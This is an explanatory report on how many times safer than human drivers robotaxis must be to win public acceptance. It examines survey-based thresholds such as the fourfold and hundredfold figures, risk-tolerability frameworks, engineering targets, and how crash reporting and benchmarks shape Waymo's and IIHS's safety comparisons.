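# How much safer than human drivers robotaxis must be to keep public acceptance, and how crash reporting affects the bar

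## What "times safer" means for a robotaxi

A robotaxi is a car for hire that drives itself within a limited service area, with no human driver on board. Passengers summon it with an app. Regulators, engineers and psychologists disagree about how much safer than a human driver it must be before the public will tolerate it. Survey respondents usually want it to be several times as safe, and one proposed benchmark is a hundred times as safe.

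Part of the disagreement is over whether a comparison with human drivers can settle the matter. *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025), by the security writer Bruce Schneier, presents two arguments that use medical analogies. A neurosurgeon wrote in the New York Times that doctors stop a trial early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical, and that robotaxis have reached that point. A co-author of the book *Driving Intelligence* argued that regulators would have halted any drug trial with so many deaths, and that it is no defence to say human drivers would have killed people anyway. The second analogy is weaker, because drug trial monitors do compare deaths among treated patients with deaths in the control group. But Schneier adds that people treat a death caused by a human driver differently from one caused by a computer, and a crash rate does not measure that difference.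 He expects the difference to change with experience.

### Robotaxis and driver-assistance cars

In a driver-assistance car, the software steers, brakes and keeps the car's distance from traffic ahead, but a person must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Its crash rate therefore measures the person and the software together, and is poor evidence about either one alone. SAE International, the engineering body whose scale the industry uses, places these systems at level 2. Robotaxis are at level 4, where the software needs no human to take over but works only in certain places and conditions.

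Robotaxis get some help from remote staff. In California, Waymo's remote staff assisted its robotaxis 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about four times per hundred rides, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

Waymo is the largest American operator. Its service reached 14 cities in September 2026, when it began letting in riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). By mid-October anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a car (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). Waymo gave 1,528,823 rides in California alone in September, about 357,000 a week and, by Hubbard's calculation, 50% more than a year earlier. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox opened smaller services in 2025.

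In China, the search company Baidu runs a robotaxi service called Apollo Go, whose competitors include Pony.ai and WeRide. More than 300 driverless cars were operating in Wuhan by mid-2024, according to Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (2024).

Waymo's cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. That is still very little driving, about as much as all Americans together do in 35 minutes.

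### How often people die on the roads

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, estimates that 36,640 people died in American traffic crashes in 2025 (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, 2026). That is 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, or one death for every 91 million miles. In 2024, 39,254 people died, a rate of 1.19 per 100 million miles.

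NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives the newest official figures, which are 16,750 deaths and a rate of 1.02 for January to June 2026. The fair comparison is with the first half of 2025, when the rate was 1.05, because American roads are usually deadlier in the second half of the year.

Crashes kill about 1.19 million people a year worldwide, or more than 3,200 a day. *Language Matters* (von Schneidemesser and Caviola, 2025), a study of how newspapers report crashes, cites this 2023 figure from the World Health Organization.

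### The safety factor k

The safety factor, written k, is the human crash or death rate divided by the robotaxi rate over comparable driving:

k = human rate ÷ robotaxi rate

If people have ten crashes over some distance and robotaxis have two, k is 5. Companies and newspapers more often give a percentage reduction, which is the same information in another form:

percentage reduction = 1 − 1/k

The last column below applies each value of k to the 2025 death toll on American roads, as if every vehicle in the country had been that safe.

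| k | Reduction | Robotaxi crashes for every 100 human ones | US road deaths in a year like 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100 | 36,640 |
| 2 | 50% | 50 | 18,320 |
| 5 | 80% | 20 | 7,328 |
| 10 | 90% | 10 | 3,664 |
| 100 | 99% | 1 | 366 |

Most of the lives saved come from the first increases in k. Going from k = 1 to k = 2 would save 18,320 people a year, while going from k = 10 to k = 100 would save about 3,300 more. That tenfold improvement would raise the percentage of deaths prevented by only nine points.

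For the same reason, a small change in a high percentage can be a large change in k. Waymo calculated a 94% reduction in crashes with serious injuries up to March 2026, which is a k of about 17. By September, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026), the company was claiming 95%, which is a k of 20.

The phrase "times higher" can also mislead. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over Waymo's first 7.14 million driverless miles, against 2.80 for human drivers. It describes this as an 85% reduction, or a human rate "6.7 times higher". Strictly, the human rate was 6.7 times *as high*, which is 5.7 times higher. Almost everyone who writes "times safer" means the ratio of the two rates, and k is always that ratio.

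### Which crashes count

A robotaxi fleet has different values of k for all crashes, for injuries and for deaths, even over the same miles. In Kusano and colleagues' data, k was 6.7 for crashes with an injury but only about 2 for police-recorded crashes. In Waymo's figures to March 2026, it is about 5.5 for injuries of any severity and roughly three times that for serious ones. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study in which Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, a k of 3.2. These results don't contradict one another, because the researchers counted different things.

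Deaths are the outcome people care about most and the hardest to measure. At the national rate, human drivers would have only two or three deaths over Waymo's 220.6 million miles, too few for a precise ratio. Most published comparisons use injuries or airbag deployments instead, so "five times safer" usually doesn't refer to deaths.

Minor crashes, by contrast, are plentiful, but those involving robotaxis and those involving human drivers are recorded differently. Robotaxi operators must report any physical contact that causes or allegedly causes damage or injury, while most human crash data begin with a police report. Waymo cites NHTSA estimates that 60% of human crashes with only property damage, and 32% of those with injuries, are never reported to the police, so it multiplies the human injury rate by about 1.5. The correction is reasonable, but without it Waymo's k for injuries would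 be about 3.8 instead of 5.5. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, and acknowledges that one national estimate may not fit every city.

How many times safer a robotaxi is also depends on whether the comparison counts every crash it is involved in or only those where it is at fault, meaning its driving caused the crash. A robotaxi that another driver hits from behind at a red light is involved but not at fault. Waymo's published comparison counts every crash its cars are involved in.

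It is easy to miscalculate k when counting only at-fault crashes, though that count seems fairer to robotaxis. Suppose that over the same distance robotaxis are involved in 10 crashes and human drivers in 50, so k is 5. If an investigator finds the robotaxis at fault in 2 of their 10, dividing 50 by 2 gives a k of 25, which is meaningless because it compares the robotaxis' at-fault crashes with all the human crashes. If the human drivers were at fault in 25 of theirs, the correct k is 25 divided by 2, or 12.5. The count also depends on how fault is decided, and a robotaxi that brakes so oddly that other cars run into it may not be found legally at fault.

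### Per mile, per ride or per person

Crash counts mean little unless they are divided by the number of miles driven. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reported that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles had tripled as its fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile had fallen. A resident could therefore be right about seeing more damaged robotaxis than last year, even though the rate fell.

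Crash rates are usually given per mile, but robotaxis drive many miles empty. Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard. Its cars had 201 collisions there, counting any contact however slight, or 6.0 per million miles. The rate is nearly 12 if only miles with a rider are counted. The rate over all miles is the right one for a cyclist, who can be hit by an empty car as easily as by a full one, but the rate per ride is more useful to a passenger comparing ways to get across town. Some of the robotaxis' advantage in injury figures may also come from their empty trips, when nobody is inside to be hurt, since a human-driven car always carries at least its driver.

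Public-health statistics often divide deaths by population instead. In 2025, the United States had roughly 11 road deaths per 100,000 people. That rate depends on how much people drive as well as how dangerously. If robotaxis were twice as safe per mile but so cheap that everyone travelled twice as far, k would be 2 but the number of deaths would stay the same.

### Safer than which humans?

The value of k also depends on what counts as "comparable driving". NHTSA's estimates of traffic death rates for 2025 range from 0.47 per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico, so Rhode Island drivers have a k of more than 3 relative to New Mexico drivers. Roads, speeds and distances to hospital probably explain much of that gap, and a robotaxi company can get a similar advantage by choosing where to operate.

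Waymo tries to remove it by comparing its cars with human drivers in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. But k still depends on the city. Waymo's cars have 0.70 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.91 in Los Angeles, while human drivers have 7.25 and 2.42. So k is about 10 in San Francisco and below 3 in Los Angeles, mostly because the human crash rate differs much more between the two cities than Waymo's does.

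A stricter test would compare robotaxis only with drivers who aren't drunk, drowsy or distracted. In 2022 Americans drove about 74 million miles for each death. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that unimpaired drivers go perhaps 200 million miles per death, according to Brookings. A robotaxi five times as safe as the average driver in 2022 would be not quite twice as safe as Koopman's unimpaired driver. The average is the right comparison for estimating how many lives a fleet saves, since impaired drivers are on the road too. But a careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi has good reason to prefer the stricter test.

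The human rate also changes, and it fell from 1.38 deaths per 100 million miles in 2021 to 1.10 in 2025. A fleet that started with a k of 5 and did not improve would have ended with a k of 4.

### What acceptance means

The lowest bar in the debate is a positive risk balance, which requires a driverless car to cause no more harm overall than comparable human driving (k = 1). The phrase goes back to a German government ethics commission, which in 2017 made a reduction in harm a condition for licensing automated cars. Because the bar counts only total harm, a fleet that halved total deaths would pass even if it killed more cyclists than human drivers do.

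An operator can pass that test and hold every permit the law requires but still lack a social licence, which is the continuing informal consent of the public and local authorities. The term comes from the mining industry, where companies with valid permits found that nearby communities could still stop a mine. Robotaxi companies have met similar opposition. In August 2023 a California commission voted 3–1 to let Waymo and its then rival Cruise run commercial driverless services in San Francisco, over the objections of city officials. Brookings recounts that protesters disabled cars that year by placing traffic cones on them, and that a crowd set one on fire in February 2024. No document states how safe robotaxis must be to keep a social licence, so that level has to be inferred.

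Researchers can estimate that level from what people say, what people do and what regulators enforce, which may give different answers. Surveys record stated preferences, the risk people say they would accept. They can include people who have never seen a robotaxi and pedestrians who would never ride in one but have to cross the street in front of it. However, respondents face no consequences for their answers, and few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between k = 5 and k = 50.

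People's behaviour shows how much risk they accept in practice, which is called their revealed preference. For example, the 1.5 million robotaxi rides in California in September 2026 show that many people find the cars safe enough for a trip, given the price and the wait. The rides don't show whether pedestrians and cyclists, who share the risk without having chosen it, accept it too.

Regulators can end a service whatever its riders think, but the American system, as Brookings described it in 2024, did not require robotaxis to be a set number of times safer than human drivers. NHTSA oversaw the vehicles and mostly acted after the fact, through recalls, while the states decided who could operate. California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked a manufacturer to state that it had tested its car and reasonably determined that it was safe, and could suspend the permit if the car's driving later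 proved unsafe.

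## Where the hundredfold figure comes from

The idea that driverless cars should be a hundred times as safe as today's traffic comes mainly from a survey of 499 people in Tianjin, a large city in northern China. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, used the same answers to derive a more often quoted figure, that driverless cars should be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Both figures are stated preferences, and they differ because the researchers compared the answers with two different baselines.

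### How the survey worked

The researchers divided respondents at random into two groups, asking 239 people about human-driven cars and 260 about self-driving ones. They did not ask anyone how many times safer a self-driving car should be. Both groups first read about road deaths and injuries in China, the United States and the world. The self-driving group also saw a description and a picture of self-driving cars, and read that they would provide everyday transport in the future.

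Respondents then judged eight death rates, from 1 in 1,000 people a year down to 1 in 10 million. For each rate they chose "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept", and the researchers counted the last two as acceptance. Respondents also judged deaths per kilometre driven, with similar results.

Next, the researchers plotted the share of each group that accepted a death rate against the logarithm of that rate, and fitted a line through the points. Liu, Wang and Vincent (2020), in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, give the lines for China as:

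human drivers: share accepting = −0.079 × ln(death rate) − 0.535

self-driving cars: share accepting = −0.072 × ln(death rate) − 0.539

The death rate here is each person's yearly risk of dying in a crash. Because of the logarithm, each tenfold cut in that risk wins over a roughly constant share of people, 18 percentage points for human drivers and 17 for self-driving cars. The lines fit the points closely, but each line is based on only eight group percentages, so the close fit doesn't show that individuals agreed with one another.

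In the last step, the researchers set the share accepting at 50% and used the lines to solve for the death rate. Half of the respondents would accept 2.1 deaths per million people a year from human drivers, but only 0.5 from self-driving cars, a ratio of 4.3. Repeating the calculation for shares between 30% and 80% gives ratios from 3.3 to 6.4, with an average of 4.7, which is the source of "four to five times".

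The ratio makes the difference of opinion look larger than it is. At about 2 deaths per million, 50% of one group accepted human driving and 40% of the other accepted self-driving cars. Acceptance changes so slowly with risk that this gap of ten percentage points equals a fourfold gap in risk. The highest ratios, for 70% and 80% acceptance, are also the least reliable because they depend on extrapolation beyond the death rates in the questionnaire, the rarest of which was 1 in 10 million. According to the trend line, 80% of respondents would accept self-driving cars only at a rate of 1 in 133 million. Without these two ratios, the average falls to about 4.

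### One set of answers, two very different numbers

The researchers then compared the risk respondents would accept with the actual rate of road deaths, which produced the hundredfold figure. The Society for Risk Analysis's *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018), a press release about the survey, puts the global rate at 17.4 deaths per 100,000 people, or 174 per million. That is about 350 times the 0.5 per million that half of the respondents would accept from self-driving cars. The researchers described this as two orders of magnitude, or a hundredfold improvement. Rounding down to 100 makes the target easier for the cars to meet, since 350 is slightly closer to 1,000 than to 100 on a logarithmic scale.

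In Study 1, Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 549 people in South Korea the same questions. They compared the answers with those of the original 499 Chinese respondents, so only the Korean data were a new test. For deaths, the average ratio between the two kinds of car was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China. For injuries it was 4.0 and 2.4, and for crashes that only damaged property it was 3.5 in both countries. The "four to five times" figure therefore applies to deaths, and Chinese respondents asked for only about half as much for injuries.

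Liu, Wang and Vincent also compared each country's actual death rate with the rate that half of its respondents would accept, and they did so for human drivers as well as for self-driving cars. (They round the Korean results down to 8 and 38.)

| | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Actual road deaths per million people a year | 85 | 188 |
| Deaths per million that half would accept from human drivers | 10 | 2.1 |
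| Deaths per million that half would accept from self-driving cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Accepted human rate ÷ accepted self-driving rate | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Actual rate ÷ accepted human rate | 8 | 90 |
| Actual rate ÷ accepted self-driving rate | 38 | 376 |

The figure of 376 for China is the product of two ratios. Dividing the actual 188 deaths by the 2.1 that people would accept from human drivers gives about 90. Dividing 2.1 by the 0.5 that they would accept from self-driving cars gives 4.2, and 90 times 4.2 is roughly 376. Only the 4.2 measures how much stricter people are about self-driving cars than about human drivers. The 90 measures how far human driving falls short of what the same population says it would accept.

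At the actual rate, China's population of about 1.4 billion has some 263,000 road deaths a year. Half of the respondents would accept no more than about 2,900 from human drivers and 700 from self-driving cars. A government that enforced those limits would have to ban human driving, yet people go on using the roads. Liu, Wang and Vincent argue that people put up with more risk than they call acceptable because they need to travel. American surveys going back to 1978 found a similar gap, with people wanting driving to be five to eight times safer than it was.

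The large figure is also unstable. It is ten times as high in China as in South Korea, although people in both countries demand almost the same extra safety from self-driving cars. The gap arises because Chinese respondents accepted about a fifth as much risk from human drivers as Koreans did, and China's roads were more than twice as deadly. If China halved its road deaths through better ambulances and seat-belt laws, its figure would fall from 376 to 188 even if attitudes to driverless cars stayed the same.

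The smaller figure, "four to five times as safe", comes from death rates far below the current ones, and the ratio shrinks as the risk rises. The Society for Risk Analysis mistakenly applied it to today's traffic when it translated the result into a 75–80% cut in current deaths. At the actual death rates, the fitted lines imply that about 15% of Chinese respondents and a quarter of Koreans accept human driving as it is. Self-driving cars would win the same acceptance if they were between two and three times as safe.

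On the Chinese line, about 19% of respondents would accept a self-driving car five times as safe as current traffic, slightly more than the share who accept human driving now. About 41% would accept a car a hundred times as safe, so most of the people whose answers produced the hundredfold standard would not accept a car that met it.

### Tolerable and broadly acceptable risk

The researchers called the hundredfold level "broadly acceptable" and the fourfold to fivefold level "tolerable". Both terms come from British industrial safety. After a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on how much risk such plants could impose. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992.

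HSE distinguished tolerating a risk from accepting it. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it properly, and still want it reduced where possible. They accept a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, its 2001 account of how it makes decisions, sets out three regions:

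- An unacceptable risk rules an activity out whatever its benefits, except in exceptional circumstances.
- A tolerable risk may continue if the operator keeps it as low as reasonably practicable, which means making further improvements unless their cost is out of proportion to the benefit.
- A broadly acceptable risk is so low that the regulator usually asks for nothing more.

HSE set the boundaries as annual risks of death. The limit is 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public living near a hazardous plant, and risks below 1 in a million are broadly acceptable. In the 1992 revision, HSE remarked that 1 in 10,000 happened to equal the average Briton's risk of dying in a traffic accident, and that 1 in a million was about a hundred times less. The scheme thus had a hundredfold gap between road deaths and broadly acceptable risk a quarter of a century before the Tianjin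 survey.

The survey answers are close to HSE's lower boundary of 1 in a million. In China, half of the respondents would accept 0.5 deaths per million from self-driving cars and 2.1 from human drivers. In South Korea, half would accept 2.2 from self-driving cars. People who call a risk of death "easy to accept" may mean that it is too small to think about, whoever is driving. HSE chose its boundary for much the same reason, because a risk that small doesn't worry people or change how they behave.

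The researchers adapted HSE's scheme by replacing its absolute risk boundaries with multiples of human safety. They classed self-driving cars that are no safer than human drivers as unacceptable and placed the tolerable region at four to five times as safe, so a car that is twice as safe has no clear place. HSE's scheme has no such gap, and a risk belongs in its tolerable region only if someone is working to reduce it. A robotaxi company that met the fivefold standard and then ignored a known fault would fail HSE's test.

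HSE also warned against applying its numbers rigidly. It called them guidelines and said they "rarely bite", because public concern usually decides the matter first. After four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began licensing providers of adventure activities, even though the historical risk of death was low. Consultation had shown that people expected a very high standard of care from anyone in charge of children. Liu, Wang and Vincent also cautioned that their own version was not meant for immediate use by regulators.

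### A taxi five times as safe

If people really want driverless cars to be about five times as safe, they should accept a self-driving car with k = 5 as readily as a human-driven car. Liu, Wang and Vincent tested this in their Study 4. They asked 120 young South Koreans to imagine riding in a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average human driver, and compared their answers, on a scale from 1 to 10, with those of 137 students who had rated a human-driven taxi in an earlier survey.

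| | Human-driven taxi | Self-driving taxi, five times as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of the risk | 4.62 | 4.61 |
| Willingness to ride | 6.04 | 5.58 |
| Trust | 6.12 | 6.02 |
| Fear and dread | 3.51 | 5.36 |

Acceptance of the risk was almost identical, and the differences in trust and willingness to ride were small enough to be due to chance. But people were clearly more afraid of the self-driving taxi, even though they knew it was much safer. A better safety record may therefore lead people to accept the risk before it makes them less afraid.

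The match supports the survey, but it can't show that five is the threshold. The researchers tested no other multiple above one, so a taxi three times as safe might have matched the human driver just as well. The gap to close was also small. In the earlier survey, an equally safe self-driving taxi scored 4.01 for risk acceptance on a ten-point scale, against 4.57 for the human-driven one, so fivefold safety was associated with a gain of about 0.6 points. With groups this small, the researchers could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

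*Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) still cites this work as evidence that the public will not settle for equal safety. The experiment and the surveys support that conclusion, at least for people imagining a car they have never used, but the evidence for any particular multiple of human safety is weaker.

### Who answered, and what the numbers meant to them

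The Tianjin respondents were a convenience sample of people whom interviewers could easily reach in parks, shopping malls, bus stations and similar places. About 80% were under 40, fewer than 2% were 60 or older, and more than 60% had been to university. Liu, Zhang and He (2019) used the same method in *The effect of population age on the acceptable safety of self-driving vehicles* and found that older people required about twice as much safety as younger ones. A sample that matched the population might therefore have produced a higher figure.

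An unrepresentative sample weakens the hundredfold figure more than the fivefold one. Respondents were randomly assigned to answer about one kind of car or the other, so the two groups were broadly alike, and the fivefold ratio is a fair measure of how these respondents treated the two. Random assignment doesn't help the hundredfold figure, which compares the answers of a few hundred people in one city with the global death rate. Peng Liu, who led the research, told MedicalResearch.com in *Self-Driving Cars Can't Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?* (2018) that the results came from a single survey and were not conclusive.

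To help people picture very small probabilities, HSE suggested thinking of a pound of sugar, which has about a million grains. Half of the Chinese respondents would accept a risk from human drivers equal to the chance of picking one particular grain from half a pound. For self-driving cars, the risk had to be as low as one grain in two pounds. The real risk on Chinese roads was one grain in about half a teaspoon. Probably few people at a bus station had a considered preference between half a pound and two pounds.

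People who cannot judge a number on its own tend to judge it by the numbers around it. The questionnaire listed rates from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million, and some respondents may have accepted rates because they were among the lowest shown. A list that stopped at 1 in a million might have produced a more lenient threshold and a smaller multiple. Both groups saw the same rates, so this effect would distort the fivefold ratio much less than the hundredfold one.

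The answers were also hypothetical, from people who had never ridden in a self-driving car. Some people's objections have little to do with death rates. ASIS's *Risks of the New Ride* describes a 2018 J.D. Power poll of 1,000 Americans in which 42% said they would refuse to ride in a self-driving vehicle and 38% said they would refuse whatever its safety rating. CoMotion's *Robotaxis' public opinion problem* reports a more recent American survey in which 42% said they would still be opposed if assured that robotaxis were 100% safe. No value of k is high enough for those respondents, so any average that includes them measures something besides the demand for safety.

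Liu told ASIS, an association of security professionals, that the fourfold to fivefold result surprised him because some regulators were then suggesting that twice as safe might be enough. He thought policymakers were paying too little attention to what the public wanted. His complaint holds even if the survey's numbers are rough, because most of the ratios for deaths, injuries and property damage were above two.

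### How engineers arrive at a hundred or a thousand

Engineers have reached similar figures without asking the public. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon, argues for a hundredfold target, the product of two factors of ten. He starts from the standard practice of building in a safety margin. For example, a designer who understands the materials well might make a structure twice as strong as the expected load requires.

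One of Koopman's two factors of ten is a margin for uncertainty. Before launch, a company can only predict how safe its cars will be, and its predictions may be too hopeful or its cars may meet more dangerous conditions than it planned for. He thinks such errors could easily make the cars ten times less safe than predicted. A team that aims for k = 100 and is wrong by a factor of ten still ends up with k = 10. The other factor allows for human expectations. Drivers overrate their own skill, a robotaxi crash gets more news coverage than a similar human one, a product-defect lawsuit can threaten a whole fleet, and a death may happen soon after launch through bad luck alone.

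Koopman's hundredfold figure is therefore a design target that he does not ask anyone to guarantee. He chose ten partly because it is a round number, and nobody has measured either margin. He also points out that extra strength is harder to add to software than to a bridge, because doubling the steel roughly doubles the load a structure can bear, while doubling the code mostly doubles the number of faults. The argument is most persuasive for a company with no track record, because much of the uncertainty that justifies a tenfold margin is gone once a fleet has driven enough miles to establish its crash rate.

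Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems, set a target ten times higher. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) put the human death rate at one per million hours of driving and proposed one per billion hours for machines. They wrote that it was "reasonable to assume" that society would require this, but offered no survey or other evidence about the public. In a footnote, they write that aviation standards and the fatality rate of air bags inspired the number, which they describe as the probability that an aircraft's wing will fall off in mid-air.

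Even the thousandfold ratio depends on a rough estimate of human driving. At the 30 miles an hour that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume, one death per million hours is one per 30 million miles. The American rate in 2025 was about a third as high, at one per 91 million miles. A car that met their target of one death per 30 billion miles would be roughly 330 times as safe as American drivers. A strict target also helped their case, because it made test driving look less feasible. They wanted to show that test driving could never prove a car safe enough, and that companies should instead adopt Mobileye's mathematical rules for safe driving.

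The hundredfold figure also comes from comparisons with aviation. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) compares 1.18 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads with 0.025 in commercial aviation, and takes the difference as a goal for driverless cars. It calls this difference "two orders of magnitude", though the ratio is 47. The Tianjin researchers used the same phrase for a ratio of 350, so the two studies agree on a "hundredfold" gain partly because of rounding. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021), a study of how much testing driverless cars need, lists a safety factor of 10 to 100 in a table of inputs and labels it an "ad hoc assumption".

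Engineers have also used the survey figure to derive safety requirements. In *Derivation of harmonised high-level safety requirements for self-driving cars using railway experience*, Filip, Capua and colleagues (2022) take from the Tianjin survey that the public expects road deaths to fall by a factor of 100. They convert this to 0.18 deaths per billion hours and treat its closeness to a limit used by German railway engineers as independent confirmation. But they spread the deaths over about 10,000 hours per person, slightly more than a whole year, so their figure includes time spent asleep and can't be compared with the roughly 30 deaths per billion hours of travel that they give for British trains and planes. The conversion also doesn't correct for the gap between the risk people say they tolerate and the risk they actually tolerate, which would make human driving fail as well.

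International rules have not adopted the hundredfold figure. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) examined the United Nations' Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, and the European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles. Both use human driving performance as the baseline for acceptable risk. The EU regulation applies that baseline to the particular roads and conditions in which a system operates, while the UN regulation does not specify the roads or conditions.

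## How safe robotaxis are in 2026, and what would prove a hundredfold gain

Waymo is the only robotaxi company that publishes enough data to calculate k. Its cars have about a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers on comparable streets, but k varies a good deal with the city and with how researchers estimate the human crash rate. The record is still too short to show that robotaxis even match human drivers on deaths.

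### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's latest analysis covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 5.6 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 5.5 |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% | 22 |
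| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 19 |

Over that distance, human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes, and Waymo's cars had about 180. These counts are large enough that random variation leaves k between about 4.8 and 6.5.

The result for serious crashes is much less certain. Waymo reports 55 fewer of them, a reduction of 95%, which implies that its cars had 3 and human drivers would have had 58. With only three crashes, the 95% range for k runs from about 7 to 94. Waymo's figures to December 2025, which cover 170.7 million miles, also imply three serious crashes. k has since risen from 13 to 19 because the cars drove much further with no increase in serious crashes.

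However, the count may be too low. Waymo includes a crash only if the police report records a death or an incapacitating injury. It marks the crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time, so recent crashes are the most likely to be missing. In their reports to NHTSA, companies label more than three Waymo crashes as serious, though their labels do not match the police categories. Three more confirmed crashes would halve k.

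The cars' advantage also depends on the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404, a k of 27. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, while human drivers would have had 169, a k of only 1.9. In most of these, another driver probably ran into the Waymo, which better software can do little to prevent. Even if Waymo eliminated every other kind of injury crash, those 88 would keep its overall k below 12.

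Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a review of 78 driverless-car crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. In one, the driver of a pickup truck lost control, and the truck broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

### The insurance institute's study

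The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, used the crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates, they had 977 incidents. They reduced these to 736 by excluding those that happened off public roads, those with a person driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as a car scraping its underside on a driveway.

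The researchers then judged which of the 736 crashes would have been reported to the police if an ordinary car had been involved. They read each report and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. They counted the 159 crashes (22%) for which their answer was "yes" or "maybe".

Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver, which had covered 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. This gives a k of 3.2, with a 95% range of 2.5 to 4. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, a k of 5.3, which is close to Waymo's own result, though the researchers used a different method. The injury figure is based on only 14 Waymo crashes, and the reports did not make clear whether anyone was hurt in 7 others. If every unclear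 crash, Waymo or human, caused an injury, k would be about 4.

The study and Waymo's own analysis disagree more about individual cities:

| City | k for injuries, Waymo (to June 2026) | k for injuries, IIHS (2021–2024) | k for all police-reportable crashes, IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| San Francisco | 10 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| Los Angeles | 2.9 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Austin | 6.2 | no Waymo injuries | 0.97 |
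| Atlanta | 7.9 | not studied | not studied |

Waymo's crash rate was higher than human drivers' only in Austin, and only slightly. Its cars had driven just 555,000 miles there and had two crashes, where human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been about half the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

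### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese companies

American operators must report their crashes but not their mileage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says this makes it impossible to know how often cars from companies other than Waymo crash. Teoh and colleagues found 10 police-reportable crashes involving Zoox cars, none recorded as driverless. Their data end before Tesla opened its service in 2025.

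Newer federal reports have the same gap. Angel Reyes, a Texas injury lawyer, counted 1,434 crashes of automated cars between June 2025 and July 2026 in *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (2026). Waymo's cars were in 1,200 of them, which leaves 234 for all other companies combined. But Waymo drives far more, so the counts don't show whose cars are safer. The federal rules don't apply in China, so these reports give no k for Apollo Go, Pony.ai or WeRide on Chinese roads. Waymo's safety record is therefore not evidence that robotaxis in general are safe.

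### Is the comparison with human drivers fair?

Waymo builds its human benchmark from state police records and mileage data for passenger vehicles. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a crash between two cars involves two drivers. Nationally, in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's crashes with the first number makes the fleet look almost twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

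The choice of streets matters most in San Francisco. Waymo gives the human injury rate there as 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS give 1.27. Waymo raises its figure to allow for unreported crashes, but that explains less than half of the gap. Waymo also gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, which raises the figure because those areas tend to be dense and have more crashes. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland. Their benchmark probably makes human drivers look too safe, but Waymo's depends on a model of how risk varies from street to street.

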